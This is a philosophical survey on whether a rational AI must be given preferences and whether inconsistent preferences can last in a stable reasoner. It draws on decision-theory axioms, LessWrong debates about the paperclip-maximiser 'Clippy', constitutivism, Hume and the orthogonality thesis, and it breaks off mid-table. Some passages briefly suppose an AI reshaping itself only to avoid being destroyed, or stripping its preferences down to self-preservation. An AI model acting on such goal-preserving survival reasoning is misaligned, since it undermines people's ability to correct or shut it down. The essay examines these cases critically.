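# Must a rational AI be given its preferences, and can irrational preferences last in a stable reasoner?

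## What the two questions ask

Philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence all study rational agents, which are people, animals or machines that weigh options and act. An agent's preferences determine which outcomes it tries to bring about. It is rational to the extent that its beliefs, preferences and choices fit together and fit the evidence. People get their wants from some mixture of biology and upbringing. A machine starts with neither, so anyone building a reasoning machine has to ask where its wants will come from and what will happen if some of them conflict.

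One argument answers both questions together. It has no canonical statement. Commenters on the forum LessWrong put forward its opening steps in 2013, and the version below is a reconstruction:

1. An AI that reasons well must care about the standards of rationality, such as keeping its attitudes consistent, believing on evidence and taking the means to its ends.
2. Those standards can be its most basic preferences, which it holds for their own sake.
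3. It can learn whatever else it comes to want, as people learn most of what they want.
4. The properties that a reasoner needs in order to operate would undermine an inconsistent set of preferences.

If the first three premises are true, nobody has to write preferences into a rational AI. If the fourth is true, irrational preferences cannot last in a stable reasoner.

The answer to one question does not settle the other. Suppose reason alone cannot determine what an AI should want, so a designer has to give it preferences. The AI might still resolve every contradiction among them, so that no inconsistent preferences last. Or suppose an AI acquires all its preferences from experience, and some of them conflict for as long as it runs. Then its irrational preferences last even though nobody gave it any preferences.

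### Preferences and the standards of rationality

A preference is a disposition to rank one option or outcome above another and to choose accordingly. This definition draws on both sides of an old dispute. Many economists hold that preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose (revealed preference theory). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment about what is more desirable, which explains the choice. The difference matters for machines because, on the economists' view, a program that always outputs one option or another has a preference between any two options put to it, whether or not anything inside it resembles a judgment.

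Some preferences are terminal, meaning the agent wants something for its own sake. Others are instrumental, meaning the agent wants something because it leads to something else it wants. The same preference can be both. A scientist may want accurate beliefs for their own sake and also because they make her experiments work. This double role is a weak point in the argument. Even if an AI needs accurate beliefs and effective plans to get whatever it is after, it may not want accuracy or consistency for their own sake. The second premise requires that wanting them in this way be at least possible.

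"Rationality" also has more than one meaning. Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to whatever ends one has. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs in proportion to the evidence. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed how AI researchers use the word and found no unified definition of a rational agent. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum understands rationality as a set of constraints on reasoning that arise from consistency requirements among an agent's attitudes and its evidence. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), a paper on how AI borrowed its notion of rationality from the study of humans, argues that treating the consistency axioms for preferences as the whole of human rationality redefines the term "beyond recognition", because ordinary usage ties rationality to having and giving reasons.

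Much depends on what "rational" means. If it means being consistent and making sound inferences, it is fairly plausible that any capable AI must be rational to some degree, but these standards offer little guidance about what to pursue. Rationality in a broader sense, which includes responding to good reasons for wanting things, might provide goals, but it is much less obvious that an AI must be rational in that sense to work.

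### What counts as built in

Whether an AI needs "built-in" preferences depends on which of several things the phrase picks out.

A designer may write the content of a preference directly. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* describes one such class of AI agents, the utility-maximising agents of the textbooks, which must have a utility function, an internal measure of how well things are going. The programmer decides what the function rewards, and the agent acts to maximise it.

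An agent can also have preferences before any experience without a designer having written them. A newborn animal's thirst, for example, comes from evolution.

In other cases the system starts with no particular preference, such as for chess or clean kitchens, but with a learning process that will produce preferences from experience. Preferences could enter a system by either of the two routes that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi trace for human bias. Bias enters symbolic AI through the rules of reasoning that people write, and it enters statistical learning through the human data on which the system trains.

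The term "built-in preference" is best kept for a preference whose content a designer or evolution fixed before the agent had any experience. On this definition, the argument's third premise allows the agent to start with a great deal of machinery, so the objection that "something has to be built in" does not by itself contradict it. The objection works only if learning cannot happen without some preference already in place, such as a signal that marks some experiences as better than others. It is harder to decide whether such a signal is itself a preference than the objection suggests.

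### The four axioms

Decision theorists define exactly what makes preferences consistent, or coherent. The definition applies to preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them, and {pA, (1−p)C} is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Coherent preferences satisfy four axioms.

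| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options. | For any A and B: A ≼ B or B ≼ A | Offered soup or salad, a diner prefers one or is equally happy with either. |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry along a chain. | If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C | Someone who likes coffee at least as much as water, and tea at least as much as coffee, likes tea at least as much as water. |
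| Continuity | Some gamble between a worse and a better option is exactly as good as the one in the middle. | If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a p such that {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B | A pedestrian crosses the road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, at a minuscule risk of death. |
| Independence | Mixing the same third outcome into two options, at the same odds, does not change their order. | For any C and any p above 0: A ≼ B exactly when {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} | Someone who prefers apples to oranges prefers a 55% chance of an apple to a 55% chance of an orange, if the alternative in both cases is cholera. |

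The pedestrian example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the cholera example comes from crazy88 (2013), in *Decision Theory FAQ*, a primer on LessWrong. The Stanford entry states independence in only one direction, that if A ≼ B then the mixtures are ranked the same way, but the theorem below also needs the converse. For example, an agent could rank a sure win first and be indifferent among everything else, from a 99% chance of winning down to a sure loss. Its preferences would satisfy the one-way version, but no expected utility function would represent them.

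John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central result, a representation theorem, in the 1940s. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries one can build from them. An agent's preferences over those lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that for any lotteries L and M:

L ≼ M if and only if EU(L) ≤ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σₖ pₖ · u(Oₖ)

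Here pₖ is the probability that L yields outcome Oₖ. The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The Stanford entry uses three holidays to show where utility numbers come from. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) is the probability of Cardiff that makes a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good to you as Bangkok. If that probability is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. If we had instead set u(Amsterdam) = 1 and u(Cardiff) = 5, u(Bangkok) would be 4. Both scales represent the same preferences equally well, as does any function a·u + b with a positive.

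The proof does not establish that an agent ought to satisfy the axioms. As crazy88 points out, it shows that rational agents maximise expected utility only if violating the axioms is irrational, which von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of the AI textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, says that readers who find every axiom reasonable must accept the consequences, and that those who reject the consequences should ask which axiom to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and lists infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as the major challenges to it. The usual defence of the axioms is the pragmatic one that an agent that breaks them can fall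 victim to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

The theorem also doesn't describe what goes on inside the agent. *Decision Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, stresses that rational decision makers only act as if they maximise expected utility. They need not calculate it or even have the concept. A machine could therefore be coherent without any code that mentions utility, and a programmer who looks for a utility function to learn the machine's preferences may not find one.

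The theorem takes preferences as its input, which matters most for the question of where wants come from. The agent has to rank the lotteries before anyone can construct u, and crazy88 reports the complaint that the theory therefore gives no guidance about what to choose. Coherence in this sense is a condition on wants that an agent already has, and an agent with no wants also meets it. If an agent is indifferent among all outcomes, it satisfies all four axioms, and u assigns the same number to every outcome. Leonard Savage, who in 1954 proved a related theorem for agents that supply their own probabilities, ruled out such agents with a separate axiom requiring the agent to prefer at least one option to another. He needed the axiom so that there would be something to measure, but the Stanford entry describes it as arguably not a requirement of rationality.

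### What "irrational" and "stable" can mean

Preferences may be irrational because they are inconsistent, meaning that they break the axioms. The standard example is cyclic preferences, where the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Incomplete preferences, where the agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, also break an axiom but look less like a contradiction. Many theorists hold that rationality constrains only the judgments an agent actually has. A common view, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that incomplete preferences are rational if the agent could fill in the gaps without violating the other requirements.

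People also call preferences irrational when they are consistent but strange. An agent that wants only paperclips, and ranks every lottery by the expected number of paperclips, satisfies all four axioms. Someone who calls this agent irrational is objecting to what it wants, and the axioms set no standard for what an agent should want. The argument's fourth premise is about inconsistency, so even if it is true, it gives no reason to expect a desire for paperclips to fade.

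The two cases are harder to separate than they look. Suppose a car buyer prefers A to B for speed, B to C for safety, and C to A for looks. John Broome, a philosopher who regards transitivity as part of the meaning of "better", would reply that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, the description of that option should include the change, and if it doesn't, the ranking should not shift. The cycle disappears once the options are described in enough detail. But the same method can make any preferences consistent, and the Stanford entry records the worry that the theory then becomes vacuous as a standard. Calling an agent inconsistent therefore requires some limit on which differences between outcomes it may reasonably care about, and that limit is already a modest claim about the content of its preferences. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, a Kantian work,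 starts instead from the concept of preference and argues that the meaning of the word rules out preferring a thing to itself. If all the consistency conditions also followed from the word's meaning, a machine that violated them would not have irrational preferences, but something other than preferences that might still drive its behaviour.

"Stable" is ambiguous too. A reasoner may be stable in that it keeps forming beliefs, making plans and getting things done. Or its preferences may be reflectively stable, meaning that it would keep them after examining them with the power to change them. A reasoner can have either kind of stability without the other. For example, a machine whose only wish is to finish a task and then switch itself off for good could examine that wish, endorse it and stop running.

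It is unclear how consistent a reasoner must be to function, but perfect coherence is too high a bar. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi review the goals that the AI researcher Stuart Russell distinguished for the field. One is perfect rationality, which means maximising expected utility with every action and is unrealistic in most environments. Another is bounded optimality, which requires only that an agent do as well as its computing resources allow. Every machine that works today falls short of perfect rationality, so a reasoner can operate without fully obeying the axioms. Anyone who holds that inconsistency is self-undermining therefore has to say which weaker properties a reasoner needs to operate.

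*A question on rationality*, a LessWrong post, presents a thought experiment about stability under self-scrutiny. Bob is a perfect rationalist with a genetic predisposition to abuse alcohol, which he manages by doing everything he can to avoid thinking about drink. A superintelligence then gives him the power to edit his own code. He deletes the predisposition, then other "inefficient" preferences, until only self-preservation remains. The post's question is what would stop a perfect rationalist from ending up there. Bob's craving was stable in the functional sense, since he lived with it, but it lasted only until he could edit himself. The later deletions are harder to explain. Bob could have kept his friends and hobbies without contradicting himself, and a preference can be inefficient only relative to some purpose. If he gave them up for the sake of survival, he must already have preferred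 survival to all of them, and being a perfect rationalist doesn't explain that preference.

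## The case that a reasoner's basic preferences are the standards of rationality

Bob, the rationalist who could edit his own code, deleted his hobbies without contradicting himself. Deleting his preference for reasoning well would be stranger, because he would have to reason, presumably as well as he could, to conclude that he was better off without it. A thinker can set aside most of its wants while it decides whether to keep them, but not its standards of good reasoning, because it uses those standards to decide.

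The strongest case for the argument's first two premises rests on this difference. No other want is needed to explain why an agent cares about consistency and evidence, and the agent judges all its other wants by these standards. On this view, they are therefore its most basic preferences.

### The exchanges of 2013

LessWrong commenters put forward the idea in 2013 while arguing about Clippy, a hypothetical superintelligence that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. One commenter held that nobody reasons well without a preference for doing so. Clippy has to reason well to make as many paperclips as possible, so it has to care about rationality. Caring about rationality means caring about objectivity, which the commenter explained as basing beliefs on evidence and not on what one would like to be true. Objectively, neither paperclips nor Clippy is special, so a Clippy that took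 rationality seriously might stop wanting to serve a blind instinct.

Other commenters replied that Clippy only has to care about what it is trying to maximise. The defender agreed that Clippy might value rationality only as a means to paperclips, but insisted that it had to value rationality either way. An opponent answered that pursuing rationality as a means to a goal is just pursuing that goal.

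The opponent seems to be right, and the two motives would lead to different behaviour. If Clippy values accurate beliefs only for the paperclips they bring, it will give them up whenever false beliefs would bring more paperclips. One commenter described a case in which humans are strong enough to destroy Clippy and will tolerate it only if it turns itself into something more human and less than perfectly rational. Clippy will make the change if it expects more paperclips that way. An agent that valued rationality for its own sake might make the same change, but it would consider becoming less rational bad in itself.

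The inference that an objective reasoner would give up paperclips is also weak. Clippy can correctly believe that the evidence doesn't show paperclips to be special and still want them, because its desire never depended on believing they were special. Similarly, a father can accept that his daughter matters no more than other children from an impartial standpoint and still put her first. Another commenter thought the defender used "rational" in two senses, first to mean pursuing goals effectively and later to mean holding a particular morality.

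In another exchange, a commenter made a more modest claim, only that an AI *could* have rationality as a goal. The commenter used "rationality" to mean what LessWrong urges on its human readers, such as consistency, avoiding bias and basing beliefs on evidence, except that the AI would pursue these as goals in themselves. They said that some people already have this goal, including most professional philosophers. The commenter also appealed to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite the thesis to show that Clippy is possible, but if an AI can have paperclips as its final goal, it can presumably have rationality as its final goal too.

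An opponent questioned whether anyone really values rationality for its own sake, asking whether you would want to be superbly rational if a nearly omnipotent tormentor made sure that you failed at everything you tried. The defender replied that someone can value rationality for its own sake and value other things too. The opponent then asked what an AI would do if rationality were its only goal. The defender came closest to answering by saying that such an AI would behave as aspiring rationalists ought to behave. This doesn't help much, because aspiring rationalists also have other goals, which come from their jobs, friends and causes.

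We can get a more definite answer by looking at what the standards require. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, gives two typical ones:

- An agent is irrational if it intends to do something, believes that some step is a necessary means to doing it, and does not intend to take that step.
- An agent is irrational if it believes p, believes that if p then q, and does not believe q.

Both rules forbid combinations of attitudes, so an agent with no intentions can't break the rule about means, and an agent with no beliefs can't break the rule about inference. An AI that wanted only to avoid irrationality could therefore succeed by getting rid of its beliefs and intentions, much as an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes satisfies the four axioms. Requiring it to believe in proportion to its evidence wouldn't give it a reason to gather evidence. A desire to learn as much as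 possible would, but that is an additional desire, and the AI would still need some way to decide whether to study physics or count grains of sand.

Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, identifies the general problem without having AI in mind. He distinguishes the formal object of an activity from its substantive object. The formal object of a hunt is the quarry, and the formal object of a competitive game is winning. Nobody could hunt knowing only that he was after "the quarry", or play a game knowing only that the aim was to win. The hunter has to know that he is after a fox, for example, and the player has to know what counts as winning. Someone who wants to do "whatever is rational" likewise needs a criterion of what makes an action rational, and any criterion will itself need a defence.

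The defender can still say, as in the exchange, that the AI will also have other goals. Then the third premise, that an AI can learn whatever else it comes to want, has to explain nearly everything the AI does.

### Arguments from the nature of belief and action

The defenders on LessWrong started from what a reasoner needs to get what it wants. Several philosophers have asked a more basic question, which is what it takes to have beliefs and wants at all, or to act at all.

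Donald Davidson, writing mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, asked how an interpreter could work out what a complete stranger believes, wants and means from behaviour alone. The same behaviour can have many explanations. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry morning may expect rain and want to stay dry. Or he may expect sunshine and want to look foolish, or believe that umbrellas bring the rain his garden needs. To choose among these explanations, the interpreter has to assume that the man's attitudes mostly fit together, that he generally does what they give him reason to do, and that he is right about most of what is in front of him.

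Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson thought that an interpreter must make it. Without it, any behaviour would fit any set of beliefs and desires, so talk of beliefs and desires would describe nothing. He compared attributing attitudes to measuring length. Nobody could assign lengths to three sticks if the first were longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first.

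If Davidson is right, anything that has beliefs and desires is roughly rational. This still allows a good deal of irrationality, and Davidson wrote about weakness of will and self-deception. But he doubted that it makes sense to attribute cyclic preferences to a person at a single moment. This puts him close to Adrian Piper's Kantian view that the concept of preference excludes some inconsistencies.

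Christine Korsgaard and Velleman argue from action instead. Their approach is constitutivism, and *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* (Katsafanas 2018) defines it as the view that we can justify certain norms by showing that agents become committed to them simply by acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, these arguments distinguish full-fledged action from mere behaviour and try to show that what an agent does counts as action only if the agent's reasons have a particular logical form.

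Korsgaard's opponents, followers of David Hume, hold that all our reasons for acting depend on what we already want. Velleman sets out their argument in two premises. The first is that a reason for someone to act must be something that would sway him if he considered it rationally. The second is that only considerations about how to get what he wants can sway him. It seems to follow that a person has reasons to act only if he has a suitable desire.

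Korsgaard pointed out that these premises allow a different conclusion. A consideration that fails to move someone may still be a reason for him, and he may be failing to respond to it rationally. As Velleman reads her, the motives that let reasons influence us need not be directed at any end and can instead be part of what makes us rational.

This is the best support in the literature for the idea that an agent's basic motives could include the standards of rationality. But it changes the idea, because such a motive affects how the agent responds to considerations, whereas a preference for paperclips gives the agent something to bring about.

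Korsgaard argues that even the requirement to take the means to one's ends is part of being an agent. Suppose a woman says she has decided to learn the piano, knows she has to practise, and never makes the slightest move to do so. On Korsgaard's account, she only wishes she could play, and hasn't adopted learning the piano as an end at all. Adopting an end includes committing oneself to the means, so an agent can't first acquire ends and then ask whether to accept the requirement.

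In Korsgaard's wider theory, action is self-constitution, which means that a person pulled by many impulses makes herself into a single agent by acting on principles. She thinks these principles include Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only in ways we could make into a universal law. *How We Can Be Free* (2025), a paper on Kant, likewise argues that conforming to both the rule about means and the categorical imperative is part of what makes something an action.

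That is much more than the argument about AI requires, and part of it counts against the argument. Korsgaard's paper *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* argues that the rule about means "cannot stand alone", because nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends. If she is right, an AI could not start with only consistency and a rule about means and acquire all its ends from experience. It would also need some principle about which ends to adopt. Someone who relies on Korsgaard for the first premise is therefore committed to a much stronger claim about what reason requires.

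Velleman argues in the essays collected as *The Possibility of Practical Reason* that action has a constitutive aim, one that determines what counts as success in action as such. Chess has an aim of this kind, since a person who isn't trying to win, or at least to draw, is only moving pieces about. Katsafanas reports that Velleman takes the aim of action to be self-understanding, and that whenever we act, we are trying to make sense of what we do. For example, people who walk into the kitchen and can't remember why tend to stop until it comes back to them.

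Velleman's aim of self-understanding is definite enough to guide behaviour, unlike the aim of doing whatever is rational. But it needs other wants alongside it, because what makes sense for someone to do depends on what she is like. Buying flour makes sense for a keen baker, but someone who never cooks would be puzzled to find herself doing it. A machine with Velleman's aim and no other motives would have hardly anything to understand about itself.

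### Three ways to have a standard

These arguments may show that every reasoner has some relation to the standards of rationality. The second premise requires that relation to be preference, but there are at least two other possible relations.

A newspaper editor may *want* her paper to be consistent. She hires people to look for contradictions between articles, and she will delay an edition to fix one. A bookkeeping program that rejects any entry whose debits and credits differ also keeps its records consistent, but only because the way it processes entries *embodies* consistency. It doesn't look for errors in other ledgers or give up anything to have fewer of them. A driver may *ascribe* rationality to her navigation system when she explains a detour by saying that it thinks the bridge is closed and wants to save her time. Her explanation works as long as the routes are roughly the ones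 that such a belief and desire would make sensible, whatever goes on inside the device.

If Davidson's argument succeeds, an interpreter can't attribute beliefs and desires to a system without also finding it roughly consistent, but the interpreter doesn't have to attribute to it a desire *for* consistency.

Constitutivists tend to be closer to embodiment. Leffler separates theories on which some aim constitutes agency from theories on which some principle does, and observes that a principle structures agents' reasoning and is not something they aim at in the way that belief might aim at truth. Even Velleman's view, which involves an aim, may not involve an ordinary want. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, notes that until 2004 Velleman presented the aim as operating below the level of the person.

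Clippy, as one of the commenters described it in 2013, embodies standards that it doesn't want. It updates its beliefs based on what it senses and takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. Its designer built norms of evidence and of means and ends into its workings, but its only goal is paperclips.

A defender might reply that embodying a standard is a way of preferring it. If a preference is a disposition to rank and choose, a system that always gives up one of two contradictory beliefs has a sort of preference for consistency. We can use the word that way, but it makes the second premise much less interesting. The bookkeeping program would have a basic preference for balanced books, but we couldn't infer from this what else it might pursue or whether it would protect its consistency no matter what it had to give up.

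Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, gave the classic reason to think that embodiment has to come first. In 1895 Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined a conversation about a short piece of geometry:

- (A) If two things both equal some third thing, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both equal some third length.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

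The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, (C): if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, and Achilles writes it in his notebook, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles asks for (D): if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and still doesn't accept Z. Months later, Achilles is still writing in his notebook.

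Achilles keeps treating the rule of inference as one more statement for the Tortoise to accept, but the Tortoise lacks the habit of inferring one statement from others. Platonic Realms' *Carroll’s Paradox* concludes that axioms alone are never enough in formal logic, and that a system also needs explicit rules for deriving conclusions from them. Likewise, a program may store "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet" without storing "the streets are wet". Storing a third sentence about what follows from the first two won't help. The program needs a routine that reads the sentences and writes the conclusion.

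The regress affects wants as well as beliefs. Suppose an AI wants to win a chess game and believes that it has to move its rook to win, but has no tendency to take the means to its ends. Its designer tries to repair it by adding a second want, to take the means to its ends. Moving the rook would now serve both wants, but the AI still has no tendency to do what serves its ends, so it doesn't move the rook. Adding a third want, to act on the second, fails for the same reason. Wanting to be rational can affect what an agent does only if the agent is already disposed to act on its wants.

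So the standards of rationality can't *all* be preferences. At least some of them have to be part of the reasoner's mechanism before any preference can have an effect. This rules out the strongest version of the second premise, that an AI's preference for rationality explains why it is rational at all. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which an AI that already draws inferences might also want to be more consistent than its mechanism makes it, as people do when they study logic to catch their own mistakes.

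Carroll's regress doesn't show that a designer must write any *preference* into the machine, since a routine for drawing conclusions doesn't rank outcomes. It also doesn't show that the designer must write the whole routine by hand. Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, took the lesson to be that learning to infer is learning to do something, and a machine may be able to learn to do it too. But learning means changing in response to experience, so the machine must start with some way of changing.

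The regress also gives no reason to prefer good rules to bad ones. A program that reliably made the invalid inference from "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet" to "it is raining" would also have a mechanism.

### Why be an agent?

David Enoch objected in 2006 that even if Korsgaard or Velleman is right that certain standards make something an agent, this wouldn't give those standards any authority. He imagined a "shmagent", which is very much like an agent but lacks whatever is supposed to be constitutive of agency. When a philosopher tells it that it can't count as an agent without aiming at self-constitution, the shmagent answers, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like," and is quite happy to perform shmactions instead of actions.

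Enoch's argument relies on comparing agency to games. The rules and aim of chess determine which move is correct, but they don't settle what a chess player should do. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) gives the example of a game in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct move, but the player should get out. The correct move matters only to someone who has a reason to be playing. If agency is like chess, its standards matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent, which those standards can't supply.

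Ferrero replies that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable in two respects. First, it has the largest jurisdiction of any activity, since playing chess, giving it up and deciding whether to take up bridge are all exercises of agency. Second, it is closed under reflection. A chess player can step outside chess to ask whether the game is worth her time, but a person who asks whether to go on being an agent, even by contemplating suicide, is still weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Velleman similarly argues that a being without the aim of agency isn't engaged in practical reasoning, so it is in no position to demand reasons.

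Ferrero holds that a shmagent that really argued with us would already be an agent, while one that merely produced the right sounds would pose no more of a challenge than a parrot that had learned them. Enoch's fallback is that we might be unable to escape agency but still take part half-heartedly, without accepting its aims as our own. Ferrero answers that people who only pretend to play chess are still acting intentionally, so anyone who tried to pretend to be an agent would be one.

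Ferrero's defence is limited because closure under reflection doesn't guarantee stability under reflection. An agent has to use the standards of agency to examine its own agency, but nothing in the argument ensures that the verdict will be favourable. Bob, for example, would have to reason in order to decide whether to delete his preference for reasoning well, but that reasoning might still lead him to delete it.

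Silverstein, who also defends constitutivism, thinks it is a mistake to call agency inescapable, because we escape it every time we fall asleep. We can't leave agency *intentionally* without first acting, but he also can't leave his office without first doing something in it, and his office "is not Alcatraz".

Silverstein follows Velleman in separating two versions of the shmagent's question. In the first, an agent asks whether to stop being one, for instance when choosing between a local and a general anaesthetic. The standards of agency answer that question, and they keep their authority even if the answer is the general anaesthetic. In the second, the question comes from a being that isn't an agent. Silverstein argues that this version makes no sense, because only something that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* reaches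 a compatible conclusion, that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent.

Silverstein's reply depends on a view about reasons that Enoch doesn't have to share. If only a further norm can explain why a norm has authority, facts about what agency is can't explain it. Constitutivists think an account of what it is for something to be a reason can. The two sides have largely traced their disagreement to this point, and imagining a shmagent doesn't help to settle it.

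In *New Shmagency Worries* (2019), Leffler grants that an agent who tries to argue itself out of agency defeats itself, but he thinks the harder case is a being that was never an agent. His 2024 paper extends the worry from morality to the norms of rationality. Many philosophers want these norms to apply universally. But if the norms apply to a being only because its psychology contains a commitment to them, they seem not to apply to a sophisticated creature built without that commitment.

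Such creatures may be only a philosopher's device among people, but they are a practical possibility for someone building a machine. The inescapability reply doesn't rule them out, because the designer is an agent who stands outside the machine's agency, if it has any, and can sensibly ask whether to build an agent or something else. Ferrero accepts that beings indifferent to the standards of agency can exist, though he sees no reason to expect them to live much as agents do. He describes full agency as the capacity to act on an appreciation of reasons and to give and ask for them. Clippy, as the commenter described it, might never do that. It picks the action that it predicts will produce the most paperclips. A constitutivist could deny that Clippy is an agent or has any reasons, but that wouldn't change what it does.

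## The case that rationality cannot supply an agent's ends

Followers of David Hume have a simple explanation of how something like Clippy is possible. An agent can find out by reasoning what is true and what leads to what, but it needs a desire before any of this gives it something to do. If they are right, an AI whose only basic preferences were the standards of rationality would have to get its ends from somewhere else.

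### Reason and the passions

Hume set out the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), against a long tradition that held that people act well when their reason defeats their passions. He said we reason either by working out relations among ideas, as in arithmetic, or by learning from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his account with someone to learn what sum will pay the debt, so arithmetic affects what he does only through a belief about causes and effects.

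A belief about cause and effect affects someone only if he cares about the cause or the effect. If we are indifferent to both, Hume wrote, the connection between them can "never in the least concern us". Someone who dreads toothache and learns that sugar causes it may start to avoid sugar. The dread came first, and reasoning extended it from the toothache to the sugar.

Hume inferred that reason can't restrain a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason produces none. This is why he called reason "the slave of the passions". He added that a passion, unlike a belief, can't conflict with the truth, because it doesn't represent the world as being a certain way. Being angry no more represents the world than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

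Hume allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases, when it rests on a false belief about what exists or when the person chooses means that won't work. In both, the mistake is in the belief. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it isn't. But no such discovery would correct someone who preferred the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, and Hume held that this preference is not contrary to reason.

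He also explained why people think reason moves them. Some desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason, which is calm too. A scholar's devotion to evidence and consistency would presumably be another calm passion. A Humean can therefore grant that an AI might value rationality for its own sake, and deny only that good reasoning alone would make it do so.

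The argument depends on Hume's narrow view that reason only discovers connections between causes and effects. If reasoning can also show that something is worth pursuing, his conclusion doesn't follow.

### Intelligence and final goals

The orthogonality thesis, which one of the defenders on LessWrong appealed to, applies a similar idea to machines. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states it as a claim about intelligence, meaning roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. In his examples, a superintelligence might have the single final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi forever.

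The thesis is about which agents are possible, and it has qualifications. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a very complicated goal. An agent may not have a goal unless the goal affects its decisions. And a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's theory supports the thesis by blocking the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that certain things are good, and that these beliefs would move it to act. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also work so differently from a human being that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

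In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends a narrower version. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and so change as it grows, such as proving a statement that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a more intelligent version of the agent could not prove. Others are too complex to be feasible, such as a goal that takes the agent twenty years to look up. Armstrong excludes both kinds and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

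The claim that rationality cannot supply an agent's ends is nearly trivial for textbook utility-maximising agents. A programmer can replace the utility function without changing the planning methods, and the machine will plan just as well for the new goal.

Neural networks and human brains don't have a separate utility function, so Armstrong also works out what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. They must believe that for some goal G, no efficient agent pursuing G could exist in the real world. On this view, no pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce one, and a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build one would fail. A well-resourced society that tried to achieve G itself would also fail, since it would count as such an agent.

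Armstrong acknowledges that these claims all follow from the first one. They show how much the denier must accept, but they aren't separate evidence. They are still persuasive against anyone who thinks a highly intelligent machine couldn't want paperclips.

The orthogonality thesis, however, leaves open whether rationality can supply ends. It implies that a machine can reason well and want paperclips, whereas the argument about self-sufficient AI concerns a machine that nobody has made to want anything in particular. Suppose beliefs about what is good can motivate a machine, but a strong enough desire for paperclips overrides them. The orthogonality thesis would then be true, but a machine without any strong desires might still get its ends from those beliefs. To rule this out, we need either Hume's argument or a closer look at what rationality requires.

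### What the axioms leave open

Suppose a machine can bring about one of three outcomes: a patient recovers, someone proves a theorem, or a factory makes a paperclip. The machine can strictly prefer either outcome in each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of preference. Two are cycles, one in each direction, and transitivity forbids both. The other six are the possible rankings of the three outcomes, and all of them are transitive.

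Each ranking can be extended to gambles by giving the best outcome a utility of 1, the middle one 0.75 and the worst 0, and having the machine maximise expected utility. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, any machine that does so satisfies all four axioms. Each machine then faces a choice between the theorem outcome for certain and a coin flip between the patient's recovery and the paperclip.

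| Ranking, best first | Utility of the theorem | Expected utility of the coin flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, theorem, paperclip | 0.75 | 0.5 | Theorem |
| Patient, paperclip, theorem | 0 | 0.875 | Coin flip |
| Theorem, patient, paperclip | 1 | 0.375 | Theorem |
| Theorem, paperclip, patient | 1 | 0.375 | Theorem |
| Paperclip, patient, theorem | 0 | 0.875 | Coin flip |
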